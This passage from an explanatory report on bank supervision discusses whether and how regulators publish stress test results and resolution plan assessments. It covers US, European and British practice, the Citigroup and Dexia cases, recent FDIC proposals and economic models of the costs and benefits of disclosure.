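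Barr wants to permanently break the link between test results and capital requirements but keep publishing results for each bank. He would raise the fixed requirements to make up the difference, and thinks supervisors could then change their models more freely as new risks appeared. The 2026 test resembles his proposal for one year, but without the higher fixed requirements.

### European and British tests

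Europe's first attempt to repeat the American success went badly. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, a body of national regulators, published results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but in November Ireland accepted a rescue from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, largely because of its banks' losses.

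The Committee's successor, the European Banking Authority, ran a tougher test in 2011. It published more than 3,000 figures for each of 90 banks, including their holdings of government bonds, and found eight banks short of capital by a total of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, passed easily, with a core capital ratio of 10.4 percent in the adverse scenario. Three months later it could not fund itself, and the French, Belgian and Luxembourg governments intervened to break it up.

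The Authority had measured whether banks had enough capital, but Dexia ran out of willing lenders. The tests also did not fully count the losses banks would suffer if a euro-area government defaulted, which was investors' main worry at the time. Supervisors would have found it awkward to assume a default that their own governments were promising to prevent. They also had no common European fund to recapitalize failing banks, which gave them a reason to avoid finding large shortfalls.

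The 2011 data were more useful than the verdicts because they included each bank's government bond holdings, which let analysts assume a government default and recalculate the bank's capital. The 2010 and 2011 tests suggest that investors gain little from a supervisor's "pass" if they think the test is too lenient, but that detailed figures can still help them.

Ireland's central bank did better with a new test in March 2011. It hired BlackRock, an American investment firm, to estimate loan losses independently, and announced that four banks needed €24 billion in capital. By then the government had rescue money to pay for it, so supervisors could publish a large number knowing where the capital would come from, as they had in the United States in 2009.

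European tests no longer have a pass mark. The European Banking Authority publishes each bank's projections, and supervisors use them when deciding how much capital to ask the bank to hold. In the 2025 exercise, 64 banks projected combined losses of €547 billion and a fall in their CET1 ratio of 3.7 percentage points, to about 12 percent. Unlike the Federal Reserve, which mostly uses its own models, the Authority has banks make the projections under common rules, and supervisors then challenge them. This draws on what banks know about their own loans, but it also lets them favor assumptions that make them look stronger.

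The Bank of England has published results by name since 2014, including those of banks that did badly. In 2016 Royal Bank of Scotland had to produce a revised plan for raising its capital. In the 2025 test of the seven largest British lenders, the combined CET1 ratio fell from about 14.5 to 11 percent, and none had to raise capital. The falls in the American, European and British tests do not show whose banks are safest, because each authority tests against a different hypothetical recession.

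The Bank of England also runs exploratory exercises, for which it publishes totals but not individual results. One was its 2021 exercise on climate change, which it ran to learn about the risks rather than to set capital requirements. The data were poor and the methods new, so figures for named banks could have looked far more reliable than they were.

### What a published test leaves out

The Federal Reserve's rules let it publish a bank's buffer, a summary of its test results, changes to its planned payments to shareholders and "other information". Dodd-Frank requires only the summary. In practice the Federal Reserve publishes a good deal about each bank, including losses on seven types of loan, but it holds back most of what went into the calculation:

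- Banks submit detailed data on their loans and other assets. The public sees that JPMorgan Chase would lose 3.8 percent of its US commercial property loans in the 2026 scenario, but not which borrowers or buildings the estimate covers.
- The test assumes that the largest trading partner of certain banks defaults. The published tables combine the loss with other trading losses and do not name the partner.
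- Each bank writes a capital plan and makes its own projections for a recession. The Federal Reserve keeps the full plan confidential, along with its examiners' opinion of it.
- Banks and supervisors exchange questions, corrections and complaints about the data and results. Most of this correspondence never appears.

The letter to Morgan Stanley is a partial exception to the last of these. The Federal Reserve published its account of the bank's arguments and its reply to them, so readers can follow a technical dispute that would once have stayed private. But it removed many of the bank's figures and the identity of the largest trading partner that Morgan Stanley had cited in its favor, so outsiders can learn that the bank won that argument but cannot check whether it should have.

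## The public and confidential parts of bank resolution plans

Resolution plans, often called living wills, explain how a large bank could fail without a government rescue and without causing other firms to fail. The Federal Reserve writes the stress test results it publishes, but each bank writes the public part of its own resolution plan. Months later, regulators publish their opinion of the whole plan, including the confidential part.

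### Two rules for two kinds of failure

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires large banking groups to give the Federal Reserve and the FDIC a plan for their own "rapid and orderly resolution". It applies to groups with at least $250 billion in assets and to some smaller ones that regulators consider riskier than their size suggests. The threshold for foreign banks is based on worldwide assets, so many must file even though their American operations are small.

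The 2019 version of the Federal Reserve and FDIC's joint rule, *Resolution Plans Required*, bases how often a group files on its importance. The eight globally systemically important US groups file every two years, alternating between a full plan and a "targeted" one, which covers capital, liquidity and any topics the agencies choose. Other groups with large US operations alternate in the same way but file every three years. The remaining foreign banks file a short "reduced" plan every three years.

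The FDIC has a separate rule for insured banks. Since 2024 the rule has required a resolution plan from banks with $100 billion or more in assets and a shorter informational filing from those with $50 billion to $100 billion. Banks that belong to the eight largest groups file every two years, and the others every three.

A section 165(d) plan assumes that the parent company goes through ordinary bankruptcy court, while a plan under the FDIC's rule assumes that the insured bank itself fails and the FDIC takes it over and sells what it can. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Redline current regulation 360.10 and resolution planning rule text* sets out the aims of the FDIC plan, which include giving depositors quick access to their insured money and getting the best price for the bank's assets.

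In both cases, the agencies created the public section by regulation, without a requirement from Congress, so they can also remove it by regulation. The joint rule, available in full in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), divides the contents of a full plan roughly as follows.

| Subject | Public part | Confidential part |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Names of the main subsidiaries ("material entities") and a description of the core business lines | How the subsidiaries depend on one another for money, staff and systems |
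| Finances | Totals for assets, liabilities, capital and major sources of funding | The capital and cash that subsidiaries would need during the failure |
| Trading | A general description of derivatives and hedging | The major counterparties, and who holds the bank's collateral |
| Strategy | A high-level description, including the likely kinds of buyer | The detailed steps, their timing, the obstacles and the proposed remedies |
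| Information systems | A description of the most important ones | An inventory of systems, with their gaps and weaknesses |

### What Citigroup tells the public

Citigroup filed its latest plan in July 2025. Its strategy is called "single point of entry" because only the parent company, Citigroup Inc., would enter bankruptcy. Citibank and the other main subsidiaries would stay open. They would receive capital and cash from Citicorp LLC, a holding company between them and the parent that has signed an agreement to support them. The group would then sell some businesses and wind down others, and Citigroup's shareholders and long-term bondholders would bear the losses.

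The public section of Citigroup's plan lists the subsidiaries the bank considers essential, describes what its businesses do and shows where the money for an internal rescue would come from. Bondholders can see that they would take losses under the plan while depositors and trading partners are paid. Readers can also see which parts of the group management thinks it could sell.

But the reader cannot judge whether the strategy would work, because that depends on figures in the confidential part. The most important are what regulators call the resolution liquidity execution need and the resolution capital execution need, which are estimates of the cash and capital the subsidiaries would need to keep operating after the parent files for bankruptcy. If Citigroup's estimates are too low, Citicorp could run out of money during the resolution, and Citibank would fail as well. The public section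 also omits the thresholds at which the parent would start preparing for bankruptcy and the trading partners most likely to leave.

Critics have complained since the first filings in 2012 that the public sections contain too little information. Most of the early ones were a few dozen pages long, while the confidential plans of the largest banks ran to tens of thousands. The agencies have since required the public sections to summarize more of the plan "to foster transparency" (Federal Reserve, 2025). The extra material helps readers understand an individual bank, but it is less useful for telling banks apart, since all eight of the largest US groups now plan a single point of entry.

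Repeated text is a weaker reason to criticize the summaries, because a bank's structure changes slowly and an accurate summary may look much like the previous one. The FDIC's rule also lets banks reuse material from earlier filings in the confidential part if they certify that it remains accurate.

The market evidence is about the planning requirement more than the public sections. Cetorelli and Traina (2018), in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, compared banks that had to write plans with a weighted combination of similar banks that did not. They estimated that the requirement raised a covered bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, which they interpreted as a sign that investors expected less government help. Investors may have been responding to the law, private pressure from supervisors or the published summaries, and the comparison cannot separate these. The study therefore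 gives little reason to think that longer public sections would affect prices.

### Why the liquidity figures stay secret

The usual defense of secrecy is that publishing the confidential part would show a bank's counterparties when to stop dealing with it. Suppose a bank's subsidiaries would need $120 billion in cash and easily sold assets to survive the parent's bankruptcy. To leave a margin, the parent plans to start preparing its bankruptcy filing when the group's total falls to $140 billion. The group now has $150 billion, and $15 billion of its short-term borrowing comes due this week.

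If lenders know about the $140 billion threshold, they can see that the bank is close to it. Each would rather be repaid now than be a creditor in a bankruptcy, so they refuse to renew their loans. The total falls to $135 billion and the bank has to begin its preparations. Next time, lenders who remember this may refuse to renew when the total is still $160 billion. Rules for the largest banks stop many derivatives counterparties from canceling their contracts just because the parent files for bankruptcy, but no one is required to do new business with the bank before the filing.

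This is a good argument for withholding current thresholds and liquidity estimates, and perhaps a list of the counterparties the bank most depends on. Even here secrecy can do harm, since lenders who do not know the threshold may pull their money early to be safe. The argument is much weaker for the rest of the confidential part. An account of an obstacle that a bank removed five years ago would give nobody a reason to withdraw money, and most of the material on committees and procedures would not either. The agencies could release this material after a delay, as the OCC now proposes to do with its old examination records.

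### How the agencies judge a plan

Staff at the Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each plan together, and the boards of both agencies vote on the result. Under the joint rule, the agencies may find two kinds of weakness. A deficiency is a weakness that both agencies believe could undermine the plan's feasibility. A shortcoming raises questions about the plan's feasibility, but at least one agency does not consider it a deficiency.

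A deficiency has more serious consequences than a shortcoming. A bank with a deficiency must normally submit a corrected plan within 90 days. If it does not fix the problem, the agencies can jointly impose higher capital or liquidity requirements or limit its growth. After two more years, they can order it to sell assets or businesses. A bank with a shortcoming usually has until its next plan to deal with it, though the agencies may then call an uncorrected shortcoming a deficiency.

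At first the public learned little about these judgments. In August 2014 the agencies announced that the plans of 11 large banks had common faults, such as unrealistic assumptions about how customers and foreign regulators would behave. The FDIC's board found the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not, so the board's finding had no legal effect. The agencies sent each bank a letter with the details but did not publish the letters.

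In April 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC disclose how they assessed resolution plans. The two agencies changed their practice that month, publishing an explanation of their method together with their letters to the eight largest US banking groups. They jointly rejected the plans of five: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible. Neither agency rejected Citigroup's plan, although they found shortcomings in it.

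The five banks had until October 2016 to correct their plans, and four did so. In December the agencies decided that the fifth, Wells Fargo, had fixed only one of its three deficiencies and barred it from setting up new international banking entities or acquiring nonbank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions the following April, after the bank revised its plan again.

The split verdicts on Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley suggest that two competent agencies can read the same confidential material and disagree about whether a bank has passed. If the agencies had published only their joint conclusions, readers would have seen five failures and three passes and might have thought the line between them was clear.

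### The disagreement over Citigroup

The agencies disagreed again in June 2024 about Citigroup. They had found weaknesses in how Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase planned to unwind their derivatives, based on the plans the banks submitted in July 2023. Both agencies considered the weakness a shortcoming at the other three banks. The FDIC thought Citigroup's was a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve did not. Because a deficiency requires both agencies to agree, the official result was a shortcoming.

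Citigroup had to show that it could recalculate the capital and cash it would need as market conditions changed. Those calculations depend on reliable data, and the agencies had already criticized the bank's data in their review of its 2021 plan. They took account of that earlier shortcoming in their 2024 letter, which the Federal Reserve published.

The information that the joint rule requires in a public section would not have revealed the problem, because an outsider would have needed the confidential estimates and a way to test them. In their letter, the agencies disclosed that an important calculation was unreliable without giving the figures. None of the four banks suffered a run afterward. This is some evidence that regulators can safely publish such criticism, but doubt about how a bank would close its derivatives in bankruptcy is much less alarming than news that it is short of cash.

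The weakness then remained public until the agencies closed it in May 2026, about 23 months later. An ordinary matter requiring attention would have been secret throughout. Citigroup had a strong reason to get the finding closed, and it told investors when it succeeded. It credited its "Transformation", the program of repairs it had undertaken after earlier criticism from regulators. According to Banking Dive, the agencies cited improvements to Citigroup's forecasting systems, models and data when closing the finding.

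### The 2025 plans

The eight US groups and 56 foreign banks filed plans by July 1, 2025. On August 5, the agencies released the public sections of those plans and 12 public sections that large insured banks had written under the FDIC's rule. Another 15 groups, five domestic and ten foreign, filed by October 1, and the Federal Reserve (2025) released their public sections later that month.

The agencies took much longer to publish their verdicts. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) announced on May 22, 2026, that the agencies had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in any of the 64 July plans. Letters on the October plans followed on September 29, almost a year after the banks had filed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026). Until the agencies published their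 feedback, the only public account of each new plan was the one the bank had written.

Some of the letters also contain little about the bank that received them. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists separate letters for Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and a dozen others, but a single template for 53 foreign banks that filed in July. A form letter may be enough for a bank with a small American branch, but readers learn little from it except that the agencies had no serious complaint.

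Every bank passed this round. Moore & Van Allen's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch but Not a Lower Bar*, a law firm's analysis, calls this a marked departure, because at least some of the eight US groups had received a shortcoming in earlier rounds. The firm also notes that the agencies gave much less detailed instructions for the full plans due in 2027. The banks may have improved, as the four derivatives cases suggest, but the agencies, which were also narrowing their standards for examination findings, may have become easier to satisfy. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, because they would need to compare the old and new plans' confidential parts, which they cannot see.

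Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote on the May letters. In a statement released by the OCC (2026), he calls the process "extralegal". He objects that the agencies have used feedback letters to create binding requirements without first asking for public comment, and gives the capital and liquidity estimates as examples. He also doubts the value of the plans because he thinks a failure of one of these groups will "almost certainly not" follow its plan.

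Gould's procedural complaint has some merit. A published letter to one bank can work as a rule for all the others, which will study it to learn what regulators want. But if the letters were secret, the agencies could still impose the same demands, and critics would have more trouble tracing them.

Experience also gives some support to his doubts about the plans. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. Investors should therefore not treat the strategy in a public section as a forecast. The preparation still has value, because a bank that knows where its collateral is and which subsidiaries share a computer system is easier to sell as well as to wind down.

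FDIC Chairman Travis Hill also wants changes, and said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that he expected to talk to the Federal Reserve about reconsidering parts of the section 165(d) process. The FDIC would need the Federal Reserve's agreement to change the joint rule, but it can change its own rule for insured banks without that agreement.

### The proposal to end public sections for insured banks

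On June 25, 2026, the FDIC proposed abolishing the public section of resolution plans and ending its own judgments on whether a plan is credible, according to its summary, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026). The proposal would raise the filing threshold to $100 billion, which would exempt 16 of the 48 banks now covered. The FDIC also excused all covered banks from filing in October 2026 and in 2027.

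The FDIC wants to drop the public section because of what it would cut from the rest of the plan. Banks would no longer have to invent a failure scenario, choose a strategy or estimate what they would be worth in a sale. They would instead supply operational facts, such as a map of their computer systems and the time each day at which they stop processing payments. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) explains that some of these requirements come from the bank failures of March 2023, when links between banks' derivatives and those of their subsidiaries complicated the FDIC's decisions.

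The FDIC would then work out the strategy itself, which is closer to European Union practice, where authorities write the plans using data from the banks. A bank that no longer writes a strategy would have none to summarize. Publishing a map of the bank's computer systems would also help hackers more than depositors.

Still, the FDIC could keep a short public section on the bank's structure, main businesses and sources of funding, all of which it would continue to collect in some form. It could also publish its conclusion about whether a bank was ready to be resolved. The proposal would replace the credibility judgment with a check that each submission meets the requirements "in all material respects". According to Cleary Gottlieb, some banks had argued that the credibility standard was too subjective and that the FDIC might apply it inconsistently. The published disagreements over Goldman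 Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup support that argument, but they also show that the agencies can publish a subjective judgment and show readers how contested it is.

The largest banking groups would still publish summaries under section 165(d) if the FDIC adopted its proposal. The public would lose the most information about banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, such as Regions, because their parent companies generally do not file under section 165(d). Silicon Valley Bank was in that range when it failed.

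## Economic models of when publishing results helps or harms

Publishing stress test results went well in the United States in 2009 and badly in Europe in 2010. Economists have built models to work out when it helps. Each model starts with assumptions about what banks, investors and supervisors know, and is used to derive the disclosure policy that does the least damage. A model can show which assumptions an argument for secrecy depends on, but not whether they hold for real banks.

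### Sharing a risk before anyone knows who will lose

The oldest argument against publication is the Hirshleifer effect, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971. When information comes out before people have insured each other, they lose the chance to share the risk. Suppose 100 neighbors own houses worth $300,000 each, and one house will burn down this year. If nobody knows which, each neighbor will gladly pay $3,000 into a common fund to replace it. If someone announces the address first, the other 99 neighbors have no reason to pay, and one family bears the whole $300,000 loss. The announcement does only harm unless someone can use it to prevent the fire.

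Banks also insure each other, for example by holding deposits in other banks that they can draw on when their own customers withdraw more than usual. A bank publicly known to be in trouble will struggle to find a partner for such an arrangement.

Goldstein and Leitner (2018) model this idea in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*. Each bank owns one asset. The supervisor can forecast part of the asset's value by examining the bank, and the rest depends on luck. A bank suffers an extra loss if it ends up with less than 1 in cash, perhaps because it owes a debt of 1 or because its depositors would run. It can avoid that risk by selling the asset to investors, who pay what they expect it to be worth. Before examining any banks, the supervisor announces and commits to a rule for grading them. In the simpler version of the model, banks do not know their own quality.

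Suppose there are a large number of such banks, and each must sell its asset for at least 1 to survive. A strong bank's asset is worth 1.2 and a weak bank's is worth 0.4.

| Weak banks | What the supervisor publishes | Price of the asset | Banks that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Nothing | 1.0 | All |
| One quarter | Every bank's quality | 1.2 if strong, 0.4 if weak | Three quarters |
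| Half | Nothing | 0.8 | None |
| Half | Every bank's quality | 1.2 if strong, 0.4 if weak | Half |
| Half | A pass for all strong banks and one third of the weak | 1.0 with a pass, 0.4 without | Two thirds |

If investors value strong banks at 1.2 and weak banks at 0.4 but cannot tell them apart, they pay the average for every bank. When a quarter of the banks are weak, that average is 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.0, which is enough for every bank to survive. Full disclosure would then make the weak banks fail and give the strong ones money they do not need. When half the banks are weak, the average is only 0.8 and every bank fails without disclosure, so full disclosure saves the strong half.

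The supervisor can do better still by giving some weak banks a pass. A strong bank's asset is worth 0.2 more than the bank needs and a weak bank's is worth 0.6 less, so the surplus from three strong banks covers the shortfall of one weak bank. Investors know the grading rule, so they know that a quarter of the banks with a pass are weak, and 1.0 is a fair price for each passing bank's asset.

Such a policy would be hard to carry out. The supervisor would have to publish a pass for banks it knew to be weak, choosing them at random from a set of identical banks. It would also be tempted to save a few more. If investors suspected this, they would offer less than 1, and every bank in the group would fail. Goldstein and Leitner avoid this problem by assuming that the supervisor can commit to the policy in advance.

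The example is harsher than their basic model, in which a bank that cannot sell for 1 keeps its asset and may still be lucky. When not every weak bank can have a pass, the supervisor should choose those with the highest value of this ratio:

(chance of ending below 1 without a sale) ÷ (1 − expected value of the asset)

A bank whose asset is worth 0.9 needs a subsidy of only 0.1, so the 0.6 needed to pass one bank worth 0.4 could pass six banks worth 0.9. If luck follows a bell curve, the banks closest to 1 should pass. Under some less common distributions, the weakest banks should pass and those in the middle should fail, because the weakest are so unlikely to survive without help.

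### When banks know their own quality

A bank that knows it is strong may refuse to sell its asset at an average price. Suppose a bank that does not raise 1 now keeps its asset but misses an opportunity worth 0.1. A strong bank's asset will pay 1.2 later, so the bank will not sell it for less than 1.1.

Even when only a quarter of the banks are weak, the price without disclosure is now 1.0. The strong banks refuse to sell at that price, investors realize that only weak banks are selling, and the price falls to 0.4. No bank raises the money it needs, whereas full disclosure would let the strong three quarters do so. A pass grade still works best, but it has to support a price of 1.1. Each strong bank then gives up 0.1 and each weak one needs 0.7, so there must be seven strong banks for every weak bank that passes. About 43 percent of the weak banks can pass, and 86 percent of all banks raise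 the money.

If the missed opportunity were worth 0.2 or more, strong banks would accept 1.0 and silence would work again. The case for secrecy in good times therefore depends on how much strong banks want the insurance. Banks probably know a good deal about their own quality, since they supply much of the data for a stress test. But Goldstein and Leitner note that a supervisor may know more about how exposed a bank is to trouble at other banks.

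When strong banks differ from each other, each has its own lowest acceptable price, so the supervisor needs several passing grades. The most efficient arrangement groups the weakest banks with the strongest. Some weak banks then do better than slightly stronger ones, so a bank could gain by damaging its own assets. When Goldstein and Leitner rule this out and forbid random grading, grades rise with bank quality, and in some cases full disclosure becomes the only optimal policy.

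Their analysis also gives a reason to forbid banks from publishing their own grades, as the American confidentiality rules do. In the example where silence saves every bank, a strong bank that could prove its quality would sell for 1.2 instead of 1.0. A few such announcements would bring the average value of the remaining banks below 1. The other strong banks would then have to publish as well, and investors would take silence as a sign of weakness. Economists call this unraveling. A supervisor has reason to prevent the resulting harm to weak banks, which strong banks have no reason to consider when deciding whether to publish.

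### Runs and the temptation to stay silent

Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2015), in *Transparency in the Financial System*, also recommend disclosing only in bad times, but for a different reason. In their model, banks are solvent but have large short-term debts, so they survive only if creditors keep renewing their loans. Creditors who know nothing about individual banks judge them all by the state of the financial system. In good times these creditors renew, so publishing each bank's condition would only start runs on the weak banks. In bad times they would run on every bank, so publishing each bank's condition saves the strong ones.

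The policy is hard to keep to because the supervisor knows more than creditors about the whole system. If it publishes only in bad times, creditors can infer from publication that times are bad. When conditions start to worsen, the supervisor is therefore tempted to wait and hope that creditors take its silence as good news. Creditors know this, so they trust silence less. As a result, the supervisor may publish too little, which makes a system-wide crisis more likely. This commitment problem arises even if the supervisor wants only to protect the public.

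In *Stress Tests*, a Smith School of Business article about the model, Chaigneau compares the problem with one that central banks faced in the early 1980s. Few people believed their promises of low inflation because they would be tempted to cut interest rates later. Governments solved this by making central banks independent of political pressure, and Chaigneau suggests that independence could help bank supervisors too. The comparison is imperfect because an independent supervisor would still want to prevent a run, which is the motive for staying silent in the model.

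A fixed schedule deals with the motive more directly. Because the Federal Reserve has to publish every year, investors learn nothing from the fact that it does. But it must also publish in good times, when, in the model, silence would have prevented runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2012) describe a tradeoff between the frequency and size of crises. Always publishing would lead to more runs on individual weak banks, while never publishing would lead to fewer crises, but one of them could bring down the whole system.

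### Public money as a condition for fuller disclosure

Chaigneau adds that a supervisor who names weak banks should be ready to help them, through either a credible program for raising private capital or government assurances. The model in *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) centers on the government's ability to pay.

Banks in this model know whether they are strong or weak, but investors do not. Each bank could borrow to make a profitable investment. When lenders think that too many borrowers are weak, they charge everyone a high interest rate and the strong banks stop borrowing. This is the "lemons" problem, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 using the market for used cars. Publishing results can restart lending by identifying some of the weak banks. But depositors may run on a bank that looks weak, which must then sell its assets at a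 loss and miss its investment.

Suppose depositors run on any bank that they think has less than a 30 percent chance of being strong. Strong banks can borrow at an acceptable rate only if lenders put that chance at 60 percent or more. If 45 percent of all banks are strong and the supervisor publishes nothing, nobody runs but no strong bank invests. The supervisor could do either of the following:

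- Sort the banks into two equal groups, one 60 percent strong and the other 30 percent strong. Banks in the better group can borrow. The other group avoids a run, but its strong members, 15 percent of all banks, still do not invest.
- Name 25 percent of the banks as certainly weak, which leaves a remaining group that is 60 percent strong. Every strong bank can now borrow, but depositors run on the banks that the supervisor named.

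Without public money, sorting the banks into two equal groups is better than naming the weak ones. Sorting makes 15 percent of banks miss an investment, while naming makes 25 percent miss one and also sell their assets at a loss. If the government guarantees the named banks' deposits, however, depositors do not run and every bank can invest. The government pays only when a weak bank's investment fails and its other assets do not cover its deposits. It must raise this money through taxes, and in the model the economic damage from taxes rises with the square of the amount raised. A government with strong finances therefore names the weak banks in more situations than one with weak finances.

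In this model, then, only fuller disclosure requires public money. A government that cannot afford any guarantee may still gain by sorting banks into cautious groups. If the lost investments are valuable enough compared with the damage from runs, that government should even name weak banks.

Faria-e-Castro and his coauthors then make the supervisor uncertain about how bad the results will be, which is more realistic in a crisis. A rich government can risk publishing the results because it can pay for guarantees if they are very bad. A poor one may withhold them to avoid large runs and subsidize new lending instead. In one simulation, the poor government spends more on average than the rich one, which the paper calls the paradox of fiscal capacity. The simulation assumes a government that strongly dislikes risk and two equally likely states of the banking system, so it shows only that the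 paradox can happen.

The paper cites three episodes that fit the theory: the American test of 2009, which had public money behind it; the weaker European test of 2010, which did not; and the European Central Bank's much more rigorous review of banks' assets in 2014, after the euro area had created a common rescue fund. The 2014 review also fits other explanations, since the European Central Bank was about to start supervising these banks and had good reason to find their bad loans first. Goldstein and Leitner caution that the main purpose of disclosure in 2009 was probably to convince investors that the government's guarantees were credible. If so, disclosure increased confidence in the same public backing that made it safe to publish the results.

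### Costs to managers, creditors and supervisors

Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, review four harms from publishing individual banks' results: lost risk sharing, short-term behavior by managers, overreaction by creditors, and a loss of information for supervisors. They leave out the harm a bank suffers when competitors learn its business secrets, because the competitors gain much of what the bank loses.

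Managers favor short-term profits when investors see a bank's results but not the choices behind them. Suppose a bank can make short-term loans that earn 5 this year and 3 next year, or long-term loans that earn 2 and then 8. The long-term loans earn more in total. But investors who can't see which loans the bank made will treat earnings of 5 as a sign of a good bank and earnings of 2 as a sign of a poor one. If many shareholders want to sell soon, managers will choose the short-term loans. If the bank reported nothing until the end of the second year, they would choose the long-term loans.

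Goldstein and Sapra cite a laboratory experiment in which experienced financial managers became more short-sighted when they had to report often and faced pressure over their share price. They also cite evidence that companies which regularly forecast their quarterly earnings spend less on research. Neither study involved stress tests, but a bank might similarly pick loans because they do well in the test, or sell assets just before it. Keeping the test's models secret could help prevent this, but Leitner and Williams find in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* that secrecy can discourage banks from investments that benefit society.

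Creditors may overreact because each one cares about what the others will do. A creditor who has studied a bank and thinks it sound may still withdraw after a poor published result, since other creditors have seen the result too. Goldstein and Sapra explain this with a model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which each creditor gives the following weight to private information:

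β(1 − r) ÷ [β(1 − r) + α]

Here β is the precision of the creditor's own information, α is the precision of the published result, and r, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much each creditor wants to act like the rest. If the two sources are equally precise and r is 0, creditors weight them equally, as they should. If r is 0.5, they give their own information only one third of the weight. Any error in the published figure then does more damage than it would if each creditor acted alone.

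A change to Argentina's public credit registry offers unusually clean evidence of this behavior. The registry let lenders see each other's assessments of borrowers, but only for borrowers who owed more than $200,000. In 1998 it announced that it would drop the limit, which opened the records of 540,000 smaller borrowers. Lenders who already had bad information about one of these borrowers learned nothing new about that borrower from the announcement, yet they cut their lending. They apparently expected other lenders to cut theirs once the information came out. The borrowers were not banks, but a bank with many short-term creditors is at least as vulnerable to creditors who pull back because they expect others to.

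Goldstein and Sapra conclude that supervisors should publish a bank's results only when they are confident in the figures, and should be most careful with banks that have short-term debts, assets that are hard to sell and many small creditors. When the news is bad, supervisors should also describe the remedy, as they did in 2009.

Finally, publication can reduce what supervisors learn from market prices. Supervisors do use this information, as when Citigroup's falling share price in November 2008 influenced the decision to rescue it. Prices are informative because traders research banks in the hope of profit. If the supervisor publishes what traders would have found out, the research is less profitable and fewer traders do it. Publication also makes prices more informative in one way, because it reduces traders' other risks and lets them trade more boldly on what they know. Publication is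 therefore safest for facts that traders could not have discovered.

*Market Information in Banking Supervision* (Ding, Guembel and Ozanne, 2024) examines how to design a stress test when a bank's creditors also watch market prices. It finds that the best test reveals little detail and sets a low bar for passing. Speculators have an incentive to identify bad banks that passed by mistake, so market prices help correct wrong passes but not wrong failures. The supervisor should therefore work harder to avoid wrong failures. This argument assumes that correcting a wrong pass is reasonably cheap, which it was not when lenders lost confidence in Dexia.

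Goldstein and Sapra favor publication despite its drawbacks. They think it might have shortened the crisis of the 1980s at American savings and loan associations, whose accounts kept mortgages at their original value and so hid the losses caused by rising interest rates. Publication also lets outsiders judge the supervisor, who will then find it harder to go easy on a bank in private. As a compromise, they would in many situations publish totals for the banking system, which reduces all four drawbacks but does little to discipline any one bank.

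### Where the models disagree

The models differ on when to publish because disclosure serves different purposes in them. If its only purpose is to stop runs, there is no reason to publish until creditors are about to run on every bank. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues would publish earlier because their model includes a credit market that can freeze while depositors stay calm. They argue that this was the situation after 2008, when officials mainly wanted to revive lending and saw runs as a risk of disclosure.

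How much detail a supervisor should publish depends on whether the greater danger is exposing weak banks or letting banks arrange their loans to pass the test. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, detail does harm because it separates weak banks from the strong ones that could support them. Goldstein and Sapra recommend more detail if a supervisor does publish results for named banks, including each bank's exposures by type of asset and country, so that investors can see whether a bank has done this. In Europe's 2011 stress test, the detailed figures proved more useful than the verdicts, which favors publishing detail.

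The models disagree about commitment because they make different assumptions about what the supervisor knows. Bouvard and colleagues assume it knows more than creditors about the whole system, so creditors become suspicious when it stays silent. Faria-e-Castro and his coauthors assume the supervisor and creditors have the same information, so this problem does not arise. They also doubt that a government could hide results for long, and point out that hiring outside consultants, as Ireland did in 2011, makes the results harder to alter. The assumption that supervisors know more seems more realistic early in a crisis, because they see confidential data from many banks at once.

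The advice to stay silent in good times has a larger weakness. The main models of Goldstein and Leitner and of Faria-e-Castro and his coauthors take the quality of banks as given when the supervisor decides what to publish, so they leave out the possibility that bankers will be more careful if they expect publication. Goldstein and Sapra count that effect among the chief benefits of disclosure, and it would matter most in good times, when banks are making the loans that may later go bad. The Federal Reserve may well be right to publish every year if the effect is large, but doing so is a mistake if it is small.

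## Whether banks tell supervisors less when findings may be published

Most economic models of disclosure assume that the supervisor already knows how each bank is doing, but in practice it learns much of this from the bank. If bankers hold back because they expect publication, the supervisor will have less to publish and, more seriously, less to act on. Regulators have long cited this risk as a reason for keeping examinations secret. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin 2015) quotes Andrew Hove, the FDIC's vice chairman, who told Congress in 1999 that supervisors must keep what banks tell them in "the strictest confidence".

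### The argument step by step

The candor argument has four premises:

1. Supervisors depend on information that banks volunteer.
2. Publication makes it costlier for a bank to admit a problem.
3. Because of that cost, banks volunteer less.
4. Supervisors cannot make up the loss by demanding records.

Examiners apparently learn things inside a bank that outsiders cannot see. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, found that public information explains about 70 percent of the variation in bank ratings. They attribute the rest to examiners' private information and judgment. An examiner's rating also stayed closer to the one public data would predict when the examiner had less access to the bank. The gap between the two ratings was 15 percent smaller for banks more than 50 miles from the Federal Reserve's office, and 12 percent smaller when examiners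 worked off site. But examiners may find their private information in the loan files without any banker volunteering it.

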